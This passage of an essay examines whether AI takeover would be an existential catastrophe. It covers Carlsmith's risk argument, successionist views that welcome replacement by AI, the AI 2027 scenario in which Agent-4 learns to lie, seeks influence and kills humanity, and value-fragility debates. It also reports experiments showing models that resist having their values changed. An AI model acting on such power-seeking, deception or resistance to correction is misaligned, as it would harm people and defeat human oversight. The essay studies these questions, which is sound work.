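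The main reason for doubt is competition. A government with complete control at home can still face attack from abroad, and better technology may not change that. Karnofsky suggests the threat might disappear because the first group with advanced AI could gain a lead equivalent to several centuries, rivals could agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space could prove easier to defend than to attack. He is far from confident about any of this. But even endless conflict between AI systems might not return power to humans. As Joe Carlsmith (2022) observes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, no single person or institution rules the world today, yet chimpanzees are still disempowered.

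### From disempowerment to existential catastrophe

Carlsmith's argument for AI risk has six steps, and he gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. By 2070:

1. It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power would help them (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use (40%).
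4. Some of these systems seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity (40%).
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%, but by May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He admitted he hadn't thought very much about the sixth step.

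Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Carlsmith worked, asked other people to review the argument, and *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2021) collects responses from twelve of them. Later, the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. Their estimates for the last step vary widely.

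| Who | Chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, Neel Nanda, David Thorstad | 98% |
| Joe Carlsmith, Eli Lifland | 95% |
| Ben Levinstein | 90% |
| Christian Tarsney | 80% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 75% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 70% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 50% |
| Superforecasters, median in May 2023 | 40% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Far below 0.1%, possibly through misreading the question |

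Neither Soares nor the philosopher David Wallace gave a separate figure for this step. Excluding the answer that may rest on a misreading, the other nine reviewers gave a median of 90%.

Thorstad's 98% is compatible with his more recent emphasis that many of the forms of disempowerment Bales describes could fall well short of existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's last step concerns the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone, and someone can think that would be terrible while doubting that it will happen. Thorstad gave the fifth step only a 0.5% chance.

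The last step has a fairly small effect on Carlsmith's total. The first five steps multiply to about 5.4%, so using the superforecasters' 40% for the last step in place of his 95% lowers the result from about 5% to about 2%. Replacing only his fifth-step estimate with their 5% lowers it to about 0.6%. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith says he is especially reluctant to defer to the forecasters about the last step because it is largely a question of ethics. That reason seems right but incomplete, because the answer also depends on a prediction about what AI rulers would do.

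Carlsmith loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that civilisation could realistically reach. Like Greaves, he worries about counting wonderful futures that AI rulers could choose but almost certainly wouldn't. If "realistically" excludes these futures, the last step assumes that AI rulers would probably not choose a future nearly as good as the one humanity would have had. It also assumes that humanity would have done something worthwhile with its power, because people lose much less potential when an AI takes the galaxy if they would have wasted it anyway.

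Carlsmith doubts that all sufficiently intelligent minds come to want what is right, a view that leads some people to expect AI rulers to choose well. If someone programs an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't lead it to try to win, or to start reducing poverty. He takes other grounds for optimism more seriously, including the possibility that the AI systems will be happy or will partly share human values. Aschenbrenner, who gave the last step a 50% probability, thought the systems' values would probably be only subtly wrong and might be better than ours. Tarsney thought it plausible that humans should have given the systems power in the first place.

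On the impartial view, disempowerment could be an existential catastrophe even if all the human survivors lived well. If the rest of the galaxy went well, the survivors' misery could make little difference to the total value of the future.

The role of autonomy in the argument is less clear. Carlsmith limits the last step to *unintentional* disempowerment. He thinks that sharing power with AI systems may be the right path for humanity, and that some of them may have just claims to political rights, but he wants people to make that choice knowingly. Suppose two galaxies contain the same happy people and machines, but humans chose this future in one and had it forced on them in the other. If only welfare matters, the two are equally good, so the forced future is worse only if self-government has value of its own. Even if it has none, choice might still matter as evidence, because a future that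 nobody chose carefully is less likely to be good.

Kulveit and colleagues seem to rely more on autonomy. They say that even if living standards never fell, humanity would suffer an enormous loss of potential because it could no longer direct resources towards ends it chose. Even the comfortable dependants would suffer this loss. An AI parent that eventually hands decisions back would never reach Carlsmith's last step, because the disempowerment would not be permanent.

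## Whether an AI civilisation would have value

The last step of Carlsmith's argument assumes that a future run by AI systems would probably be much worse than one run by people. Some writers doubt this. If the systems that took over were happy, or filled the galaxy with beings who were, an impartial observer might judge that the future had lost very little of its value, however badly the systems treated humans during the takeover.

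### Being good and wanting good

An AI successor could matter because it is a moral patient, whose own life can go well or badly. It could also matter because of what it brings about, even if it feels nothing. Christiano drew this distinction in a 2018 essay, under the heading of being good versus wanting good.

An AI could easily have feelings without creating a valuable future, or create one without having feelings. Suppose that Harbour, the port-running AI, feels satisfaction whenever a ship leaves on time. People would then have a reason not to mistreat it, but it would still want a galaxy of pointless ports. If Harbour instead felt nothing but wanted to create as many happy families as possible, nobody could harm it, and it might build a wonderful future.

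Christiano thought that what an AI wants matters far more in the long run, since its wants determine how it uses everything within reach. He worried that compassionate people would argue, rightly, for caring about the welfare of AI systems and then slide into accepting whatever those systems chose to do. The slide will be tempting, because companies will be able to train AI systems to seem as sympathetic as possible. (He saw the opposite danger too, since people have often been terrible to creatures that deserved their sympathy.)

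AI systems kept under human control may still be mistreated. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if developers create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to keep control of them and also avoid mistreating them. A human-run future could therefore contain a great many badly treated machines, and anyone comparing it with an AI-run future would have to count them.

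Christiano called an unaligned AI a "good successor" if he would rather hand it the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor's future must be worth more than 90% as much as an aligned AI's. He guessed that an unaligned AI's flourishing would, on average, recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align it, but said that more thought could change his estimate to zero or to more than 90%.

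### A civilisation in a simulation

To show that good successors are at least possible, Christiano described a deliberately implausible way to build an AI. The developers simulate Earth and wait for evolution to produce intelligent life, restarting the simulation whenever that fails. When the simulated civilisation is slightly less mature than ours, they show it the real world and hand over control. Its members run on computers, so they think much faster than we do and would soon overtake us.

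Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want. Nobody has trained these beings to do what humans want, so they are unaligned in that sense. (One reader objected that a civilisation with values like ours is aligned in every way that matters.) But they came from roughly the same process that produced us, and it is hard to say why their values should count for less than ours. Christiano doubted, for example, that it would matter if the planets in the simulation were 10% smaller than real ones.

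If civilisations everywhere did this instead of risking misalignment, each would give up its own world, and simulated civilisations would receive worlds in return. Christiano thought that this exchange would be much better for everyone than a 10% chance of extinction. But selfish civilisations would accept a world without ever giving one up, so he proposed testing the simulated beings first and releasing only those who would make the same offer to others. If one civilisation in ten passed, the developers would have to run about ten simulations to find one that did.

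Developers applying the test have to look more than one step ahead. A reader pointed out that a civilisation willing to hand its world to anyone would be a bad choice, since that amounts to picking the next owner at random. The developers would also have to predict how aliens would behave in situations that would take too much computation to simulate in full. Christiano thought that simulating particular people and groups facing the key decisions might be enough, while the reader suspected that predicting the aliens' behaviour could be about as hard as alignment.

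Christiano added a selfish reason to be generous, similar to the one that might lead a conquering AI to spare people. We might be in a simulation that tests our generosity, and offering our world to others may be how we get out. This works only if the testers can tell sincere generosity from an act. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a 2023 commentary on the essay, also notes that running such simulations may cause enormous suffering, because beings who evolved as we did would presumably feel pain as we do.

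The thought experiment is a fairly strong argument that some unaligned AI would be worth having, but it gives much less reason to expect this from the AI systems that companies build. Those systems learn from human writing, but companies then train them to score well on tasks, which is not how any evolved creature got its values.

Christiano would still choose an aligned AI over an unaligned one that was probably a good successor. With an aligned AI, people can take as long as they like to work out what is worth creating, and can still hand over control later, a step they could not undo. He regarded good successors as a fallback in case alignment proves too hard.

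### The case that AI goals are worthless by default

Many people who expect a takeover also expect nothing of value to come of it. Like Carlsmith, they think that intelligence can serve almost any goal. Humans use their intelligence to get joy, curiosity and friendship, but an AI could plan far better than we do without having or wanting any of them. Unless developers manage to instil the right goals, it will use nearly everything it controls to pursue something else. The result would contain little of value, and only by accident.

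The future might not contain anyone. Bostrom compared such a world to a Disneyland without children, with amazing technology and nobody there to enjoy it. People who hold this view would probably not call what Harbour builds a "civilisation".

People disagree widely about whether training would miss everything humans care about. But the claim that no one in an AI civilisation would be conscious goes beyond what anyone knows about consciousness. Barnett points out that many people think both humans and octopuses are conscious, and their last common ancestor was a simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different animals, it may be a common result of building a sophisticated mind. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by how a system processes information, which a machine could in principle do as well as a brain.

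The octopus is only moderately good evidence about AI because octopuses, like humans, have neurons and evolved in bodies that they had to feed and protect. An AI system might plan shipping across a galaxy without needing anything like hunger or pain. Barnett replies that AI systems trained to act in complicated physical surroundings might face pressures like those animals faced, but nobody knows how much of the similarity matters.

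Conscious AIs would not necessarily have good lives. One reader of Christiano's essay warned that pain might be an efficient way to control worker robots. A ruling AI indifferent to suffering would have no reason to look for a kinder method, and it might create vast numbers of workers. A commenter replying to Barnett thought that minds clever enough to foresee the results of their actions might not need anything as crude as pain, but might still find fear and stress useful. Uncertainty about consciousness makes an AI future harder to dismiss as worthless, but such a future could also be much worse than an empty galaxy.

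### Barnett's case that humans would do no better

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (Barnett, 2024), Barnett considers total utilitarianism, an impartial view on which more welfare always makes for a better world. Someone who holds this view might be expected to care about alignment more than anything else. Barnett argues that they have surprisingly little reason to:

1. Total utilitarians count an AI's welfare exactly as much as a human's.
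2. Unaligned AI systems are about as likely to be conscious as aligned ones, because developers will build and train both in similar ways.
3. Aligned AI systems would carry out human preferences, and most people do not particularly want to maximise the world's total welfare.
4. So it is unclear whether aligning AI would increase total welfare at all.

Even if the second premise holds, one could object that AI systems would have silly goals. Barnett answers that humans have silly goals too. A person's wish for a luxury watch seems no nobler than an AI's wish for a paperclip, but getting the watch can make the person happy. If making paperclips gives an AI the same satisfaction, a utilitarian should count that satisfaction. Barnett also doubts that real AI systems would have such strange goals, because they learn so much from human data.

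Barnett supports the third premise by pointing to what people do now. Apart from having children, which is becoming less common, people mostly create conscious creatures to use them, as when they raise animals for meat. Most people also want to preserve nature, even if a forest could be replaced by data centres running huge numbers of happy AI minds. Barnett expects that people with aligned AI would mainly spend their new wealth on themselves and their families.

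Greenblatt objected to this argument in a comment on the post. He predicted that nearly all future welfare would come from deliberate attempts to create it, rather than as a by-product of ordinary economic activity. A computer running the best life anyone can design might produce far more welfare than the same computer managing a warehouse.

Suppose, for illustration, that a unit of computing power produces 1 unit of welfare in ordinary use and 100 when someone uses it to create the best possible lives. A human civilisation that devotes a tenth of its computing power to this averages 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9 units of welfare per unit of computing power. An AI civilisation that devotes none averages 1. Even if only one human in a hundred cared about creating such lives, and they used 1% of the computing power to do it, the human average would be about 2.

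Greenblatt thought that the few people who want to create as many good lives as possible could end up with more than their initial share. If most people want status, they may spend their money on land on Earth or the prettiest stars, and the few could then buy computing power from them quite cheaply.

AI systems might also try to create good lives, but Greenblatt suspected that their idea of a good life would differ from his. Two civilisations could both try to create the best experiences, and each could consider the other's efforts a hundred times less valuable than its own for the same computing power. In the example above, an AI civilisation that spent a tenth of its computing power this way would then still average only 1. He expected thoughtful humans to converge on views closer to his own if they had long enough to reflect.

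Barnett doubted that altruism deserves this much weight, arguing that an AI that selfishly makes itself extremely happy adds as much welfare as one that makes a stranger equally happy. Greenblatt replied that selfish beings have little reason to create many others, so most of the available resources would not go towards welfare. He also thought that current training methods are more likely to produce AIs that care about outcomes in the world than ones that care about their own experiences.

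Another commenter supported Greenblatt with a toy model in which a million sets of values fit human moral concepts and humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. Your values get a thousandth of the total weight if all the values humans hold count equally, but only a millionth on average if an AI's values are a random selection from the million. By your own standards, human control is therefore a thousand times better in this model.

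Barnett asked whether the same reasoning should make people fear their own grandchildren. Utilitarianism barely existed five hundred years ago, so human values clearly change a lot without AI. The commenter accepted some of this, but expected to share much more with future humans than with an unaligned AI. That seems right, although the toy model understates how much an AI might share with us, because a system trained on human writing doesn't draw from the million at random.

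Barnett also rejects the argument for keeping options open. Waiting is valuable only if the people who decide later will choose well, and Barnett sees no impartial reason to trust future humans more than AI systems. Another drawback of waiting is that the people alive today will grow old and die in the meantime. Barnett's argument gives utilitarians a good reason not to assume that humans will choose wisely, but it does not remove the difference between correctable and permanent mistakes.

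Greenblatt admitted that he had not made a full case for human control, and Barnett said that the premise that aligned AI would create more welfare was not particularly implausible. They disagree largely about what each kind of civilisation would choose to make. Someone could agree with Barnett that unaligned AI systems would be conscious and also agree with Greenblatt that they would waste most of the galaxy.

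### Replacing humanity on purpose

A bolder view is that people should want AI to replace them. The philosopher Derek Shiller gives the most careful argument for this in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017):

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and prejudice.
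3. If we can greatly improve the lives of future generations at comparatively little cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who those generations are.
4. Resources are limited, and artificial creatures could live better lives than humans with the same land, energy and materials.
5. So once we can create such creatures, we should let humanity die out and leave the resources to them.

Shiller defends the third premise by analogy with climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by ruining the climate, even though our choices affect who is born later, so the victims would otherwise never have existed. Since ruining the climate would not make those particular people worse off, it seems to be wrong because it means choosing a future with less welfare over one with more. If so, declining to create a much better future looks wrong for the same reason.

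Shiller responds to several reasons for keeping humans anyway. If struggle and imperfection give life depth, designers could give artificial creatures whatever limitations were good for them, and it would be an amazing coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount of misery. Medicine might perfect humans instead, but Shiller expects that to be harder than starting from scratch, and human bodies would still need a lot of food and space. If humans are worth preserving for the sake of diversity, that would require only a few small communities.

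Shiller imagines each generation choosing to be smaller than the last, with artificial descendants for company, and doesn't want anyone to be killed or forced to give up having children. Shiller leaves open whether this is a duty or merely a decent thing to do. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher defends the milder claim that creating such beings could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would go on after us.

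Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, is much less cautious. He has said that AI could "displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession", according to *my cover story in jacobin on ai capitalism and the x risk*, an EA Forum post. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* (2025), he compared AI systems to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to switch off a child who misbehaved. When asked about AI wiping out humanity, he said he saw nothing sacred in human DNA.

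Christiano has a good answer to the comparison between AI and children, which is that AI is also like the corporations we create. We can easily imagine our artificial children spreading through space and making their own strange art, but an automated PepsiCo might spread just as far while maximising some distorted version of profit. Neither comparison is accurate enough to establish what goals AI systems will have. The comparison with children also overlooks that a child inherits a human brain, and so is still human even if raised badly.

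Others hold views like Sutton's. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium in New York in September 2025 on building a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take over. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. The organiser, Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame that humanity carries. He thought that if AI could carry it much further, and have kinds of experience that we can't imagine, we should consider letting it. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

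Samuel replies that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. This is true, but happy machines would be valuable to themselves too. Uncertainty about consciousness is a more serious problem for Faggella. If the machines turned out to feel nothing, consciousness would end everywhere, and nobody would be left to notice the mistake. Shiller grants that it is very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know we had created a conscious mind. The AI researcher's remark doesn't address this problem, since a library also preserves human writing without being conscious.

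People who want a successor to humanity disagree about what it should be. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that many who reject replacement by AI still want posthumans to replace our species, as long as those posthumans are transformed versions of people like themselves. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) wants people to give AI systems most high-stakes decisions, but only once the systems are aligned and well tested. In late November 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, denied that he or the company supported such a handover, but Williams (2026) was unconvinced in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*.

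A misaligned takeover would not satisfy Shiller's conditions. Shiller assumes that designers can choose what the successors are like, but misalignment means the designers got something they did not intend. Shiller also requires that living people lose comparatively little from the change. Someone could therefore accept every premise of the argument for replacement and still have no reason to welcome Harbour.

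### The people who did not agree

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander imagines humans intercepting messages from technologically superior aliens, revealing a plan to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are presumably conscious and have hopes of their own, but hardly anyone would object if humans used some ingenious way to defeat them. Alexander thinks it would be very strange to call this prejudice, just as it would be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

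Even if the aliens went on to have excellent lives on Earth, they would have had no right to kill the people already there. Suppose a gang murders a family for its farm, and the murderers' grandchildren grow up happily on the land. The grandchildren have done nothing wrong, and their happiness is good. But the family still had a right not to be murdered, and they don't benefit from that happiness. A takeover that killed eight billion people would likewise gravely wrong each of them, even if the machines that followed were happier than humans had ever been.

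Barnett agrees that human extinction from AI would be bad mainly because of the deaths of people alive at the time. But billions of people will die over the next several decades anyway unless lifespans become much longer, and Barnett doesn't think extinction would be far worse than that. This comparison leaves out how much life each person loses and whether someone or something killed them, both of which matter. A child killed in a takeover would lose almost all the life they could expect, while a person who dies at eighty-five has usually had most of it.

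A strict total utilitarian could accept all this and still conclude that enough happy machines, such as trillions of them, would outweigh the deaths. But they would have to be confident that the machines were conscious, that their lives were good, and that humans would not have created something as good without the killing. If humans with an aligned AI could have built the same happy machines a century later, the takeover would have added only one more century of those machines' lives.

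People can also be wronged without being killed. In one version of AI rule, humans live comfortably but decide nothing important. They might have agreed to this, but nobody asked them. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 Americans, which found that they do not see Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia as positive. Even if a poll were favourable, the people who said no would not have agreed to give up their lives. Shiller's gradual version avoids this problem because each person decides whether to have children.

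The people who built Harbour can wrong others, though it may sound odd to say that Harbour itself does if it feels nothing and cannot understand why killing is wrong. A company that released an AI system knowing that it might kill everyone would be risking billions of people's lives without their permission. The possibility that the AI might turn out to be a worthy successor would not excuse this.

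Once the successor AIs existed, they would have claims too. Suppose a few humans survive on a reserve and, a thousand years later, find a way to switch off every machine in the galaxy. By then most of the machines are happy, and they were built on other planets long after the killing. The survivors might be entitled to their freedom and to the return of Earth. But if the machines are moral patients, switching them all off would be another mass killing of beings who had done nothing wrong.

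## AI systems that inherit part of human values

An AI successor might share some human values and lack others. Today's models learn first from a vast amount of human writing and then from human approval, so they probably pick up at least some of what people care about. In one ending of the Harbour story, the port-running AI kills everyone but fills the solar system with minds that have a distorted attachment to friendship and curiosity. People disagree about how much such a future would be worth. A small distortion might remove nearly all of its value, and it could even be worse than a galaxy of empty ports.

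### How training passes on some values and distorts others

A model is first trained to predict text that people wrote. To predict what a nurse or a swindler would write next, it has to learn a good deal about what nurses and swindlers want. AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI takeover published in 2025, includes a guess that the resulting model can imitate almost any author and understands human concepts fairly well, but isn't committed to any one author's values.

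Developers then train the model to behave as a single character, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. In the scenario, this works until the company trains the model to finish long and difficult tasks, where honesty sometimes lowers its score. The model can come to interpret "honest" more loosely, so that convenient phrasing no longer counts as a lie. It can also come to weigh its values differently and accept lying when a task requires it. And a model that gathered resources to help its users may keep gathering them after that reason no longer applies.

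Human approval also distorts training, because graders can check some claims but elsewhere can't tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest, so they reward both. By the end of training in the scenario, a system called Agent-4 has drives to write working code, to learn and to gain influence, but almost no concern for what people want. All this is speculation, as the scenario states, and researchers have not agreed on what goals early advanced systems would have.

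### The approving creatures

In one of the scenario's two endings, the company keeps racing against China, and Agent-4 designs a successor to make the world safe for Agent-4. In mid-2030 the AI in charge releases biological weapons that kill most people within hours. Drones hunt down the survivors, and robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies.

By 2035, laboratories, datacentres and particle colliders cover the Earth. Bioengineered creatures that resemble people, but are "to humans what corgis are to wolves", sit in office-like rooms all day. They look at reports of what is going on and excitedly approve of everything, because this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

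It is unclear whether anything human survives here. Everyone who was alive in 2029 is dead. The brain scans might make a revival possible, but in 2035 they are files in a memory bank. The creatures are a harder case because an AI built them for its own purposes, presumably starting from human DNA, whereas corgis descend from wolves through an unbroken line of births. Someone who counts any being of human ancestry as a descendant could say that humanity isn't extinct, but few people who hope for human survival are hoping for this outcome.

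The approval also preserves little of what humans value. Training rewarded Agent-4 for winning approval, and it still gets approval, but from creatures that would praise anything. Praise from a person means something because that person could have criticised the work instead.

Curiosity seems to have come through in better shape. Agent-4's research is real and successful, and many people count the search for knowledge among the best things humans do. So the most human thing left on Earth may be in the laboratories rather than in the creatures that look like us. (It would be worth much less if nobody in the laboratories enjoyed finding anything out.)

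### Why one missing component might ruin the rest

Yudkowsky would expect a future like this to be almost worthless. In *Value is Fragile*, a January 2009 essay, he argued that a future without a detailed and reliable inheritance from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". He would be glad of a galaxy full of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't begin to understand, but he thought such a galaxy would come about only if something with values like ours aimed for it.

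Each of Yudkowsky's examples removes one part of human values and keeps the rest. A mind that never got bored might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted the feeling of discovery, but didn't care about discovering anything, might have that feeling constantly and learn nothing. Another might make real discoveries with no one there to enjoy them, though he wasn't sure that this was possible.

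Yudkowsky argues that endless repetition is pointless only to a mind that already dislikes repetition, so a superintelligence need not find it pointless. Any good planner explores for a while to find the best option. Once it has found the best one by its own standards, it has no reason to keep looking. Humans want novelty for its own sake because evolution happened to give them that desire.

The claim depends on how we combine the different parts of a future's value. If we score a future from 0 to 1 on happiness, variety, contact with reality, consciousness and freedom, we could calculate its total value by multiplying the five scores or by averaging them.

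| Future | Scores multiplied | Scores averaged |
|---|---|---|
| All five at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variety at 0.01, the rest at 1 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| All five at 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.90 |

An AI that leaves out variety loses 99% of the value if the scores multiply, but about 20% if they average. Neither formula is likely to be right for everything people care about. Consciousness is a plausible multiplier, since happiness hardly counts as happiness if nobody feels it. Variety is a less plausible one. A galaxy of people who enjoy the same wonderful afternoon forever sounds disappointing, but it is hard to believe it's worth only a hundredth as much as one where the afternoons differ.

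In the last row, an AI that gets everything slightly wrong keeps more than half of the value, even when the scores multiply. A small error is disastrous only if something turns it into a score near zero.

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith describes the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument that this would happen. The argument is called extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. If Harbour's idea of friendship were the number of messages two minds exchange, it would work fairly well among people, because close friends usually talk more than strangers. But Harbour could choose from every physically possible arrangement of matter, and the one with the most messages would probably be a vast number of tiny transmitters sending each other the same signal. Having the highest possible message count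 is almost no evidence that an arrangement contains friendship, so we should expect to find roughly none, as in a random heap of matter.

Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the measure diverges from the real thing. He also cites Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are unusual kinds of small difference, since each removes a whole component of human values. An AI that has read millions of novels seems more likely to have a slightly odd idea of boredom than no idea of it. Something can also be plentiful without anyone aiming for it. One objection in the discussion of *On the fragility of values* is that the modern world makes a great deal of carbon dioxide without trying to maximise it.

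Adding something pointless to an AI's values may also do less harm than leaving something out. Suppose an AI maximises U + W, where U measures everything we care about and W measures something silly that can contribute at most one unit. The AI could always choose the best world according to U, so the world it does choose can be at most one unit worse by that measure. *On the fragility of values* reaches a similar conclusion, that a world run by such an AI will be good if one unit is small on U's scale. But if W has no maximum, such as the number of ships loaded, and every galaxy can produce more of W than of U, the AI will fill every galaxy with ports.

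### Whether other people's values are fragile too

Carlsmith's main objection is that the argument from extremal Goodhart seems to apply to people as well. It sets no minimum on how different two sets of values must be before their ideal futures diverge. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content for people to repeat their best experiences forever, or to live in machines that simulate a wonderful life. If Yudkowsky is right that either choice would ruin the future, these friends are, by his standards, in the same position as an AI that wants paperclips.

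Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral theories to train lines around San Francisco. The lines all follow the same route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, then split, with one ending in Richmond and another in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, most moral theories agree that you should give to charity and not steal from the poor, but they diverge when taken to extremes. Utilitarianism might recommend filling the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious morality might have everyone sing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

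Selfishness makes the problem worse, since two complete egoists would each want the galaxy for themselves. The argument also applies to your own future self, because falling in love or reading a book changes what you care about, at least a little. A sufficiently nervous person would therefore not trust their future self with the galaxy. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky holds this view, but someone who wants to trust people and distrust AI systems has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't rule out trusting people.

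One possible reply is that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended. People share genes, brains and much of their upbringing, but nobody has shown that this is enough to make them agree. Even if two people never agreed, they might still find each other's ideal futures perfectly good, in which case their values wouldn't be fragile in the relevant sense.

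Another reply is that an AI's values are much further from ours than any human's are. That is probably true of Agent-4. But this reply replaces the claim that slightly wrong values ruin the future with the much weaker claim that very wrong values do. We would then have to investigate how far a particular AI's values are from ours. Carlsmith thinks that plenty of humans would create a future far better than one full of paperclips if they controlled it. If so, the fragility argument fails at some step when applied to humans, and it might fail at the same step for some AI systems.

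Caring about what other people want can also protect their values. Someone who would happily spend eternity in an experience machine doesn't have to put Yudkowsky in one if they care about what he wants. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that some human value systems include this kind of niceness. An AI that inherited this niceness and little else might leave more room for human values than one that inherited our tastes in music, food and friendship but not our reluctance to impose them.

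Fragility also gives an AI a reason to take power. If small differences in values are disastrous, an AI with nearly human values would find a future run by humans nearly worthless, just as we would find a future run by it. It would then have almost as much to gain from a takeover as an AI that wanted only paperclips. Carlsmith suggests that people could reduce this danger by credibly committing to a future that AI systems would also find acceptable.

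### When nearly right is worse than completely wrong

While an AI that only wants to make paperclips has no particular interest in creating minds, one that cares about minds in a distorted way might create a great many of them and give them terrible lives. Brian Tomasik, who writes on the website Reducing Suffering, calls such cases near misses.

Tomasik's simplest example is an AI that has a perfect description of human values until a cosmic ray flips a sign in its goal and it starts to minimise them. He hopes this is unrealistic, and worries slightly more about a sign error by a human developer. Small slips do sometimes reverse a meaning. In 2016 a staff member on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign described a hacker's email as "legitimate", having meant to type "illegitimate", and the hackers got into the campaign chairman's account. A reply of gibberish would have done no harm. In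 the multiplied scores above, changing happiness from 1 to −1 and leaving everything else at 1 changes the total from 1 to −1, so the result is worse the more accurately the AI has learned the rest of our values.

For someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering, even a tiny chance that an AI's goal is reversed could matter. Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the maximum possible suffering. An AI that opposes suffering can remove at most that millionth, while the same AI with its goal reversed would add nearly all the rest. On these numbers, trying to build such an AI does more harm than good in expectation if the chance of a reversal is above about one in a million. He calls the calculation simplistic, and developers could guard against a reversal with fairly ordinary checks.

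The mistake in his other main example would be harder to catch. People ask an AI to fill the galaxy with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly off, and it creates trillions of minds with severe depression or anxiety. Each would suffer far less than the victims of an AI that was aiming for suffering. But the developers might not find the mistake by testing, because nobody can directly observe whether a mind is happy.

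*Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) describes further cases. An AI might protect humans but ignore the suffering of animals in its simulations. People who want to punish outsiders might build an AI with the same goal. An AI that aims to maximize happiness might allow a lot of suffering along the way, because preventing it would delay the happiness.

Similar things happen without AI. Some Buddhists buy captive animals to set them free, and traders trap animals to sell to these buyers, sometimes recapturing ones that were released. This trade wouldn't exist if nobody cared about animals. Tomasik presumes that human concern for animals still prevents more suffering than it causes.

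Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale is comparable to the risk of extinction in severity and probability. Their claim covers suffering from all causes, of which near misses may be a small part. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that an AI with odd goals about humans could make the future somewhat worse than nothing, though probably much less bad than a universe designed for suffering.

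Tomasik expects the risk of a near miss to be close to zero with no alignment research, to rise as developers begin to aim AI at human values, and to fall again as they get better at it. He doesn't know whether more alignment work would now raise or lower the risk. He is also unsure whether near misses are worse overall. A nearly aligned AI might know enough to avoid the worst kinds of pain, while a paperclip-maker would simulate creatures in agony if the simulations were useful. The risk of near misses therefore doesn't show that people should stop trying to align AI. Tomasik suggests more research on avoiding near misses in particular.

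### What current models seem to value

Experiments give some idea of which human values current models have inherited. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders, so that a model that always picked the first option would be counted as indifferent.

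The researchers then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. As models grew, their preferences also became more alike. Mazeika and colleagues think this is probably because the models train on much of the same text. You would expect this similarity if models get their values largely from human writing, but it doesn't show that they learn human values accurately.

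Some of the preferences were disturbing. The researchers compared how GPT-4o ranked saving different numbers of lives in different countries, and calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The model might well deny these preferences if asked about them directly.

In these comparisons, the value that a model gives to N lives often fits a·ln(N) + b very well, where a and b are constants. If this held at every scale, going from one life to ten would add as much value as going from 100 million to a billion. Humans are also bad at caring about large numbers, but an AI that planned the future this way would have a badly distorted version of our concern for life.

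The results on power were mixed. Larger models tended to dislike outcomes in which an AI gains power by coercion, with some exceptions. They were also more opposed to having their own values changed. However, these were all answers to hypothetical questions, and choosing "A" or "B" had no consequences for the model.

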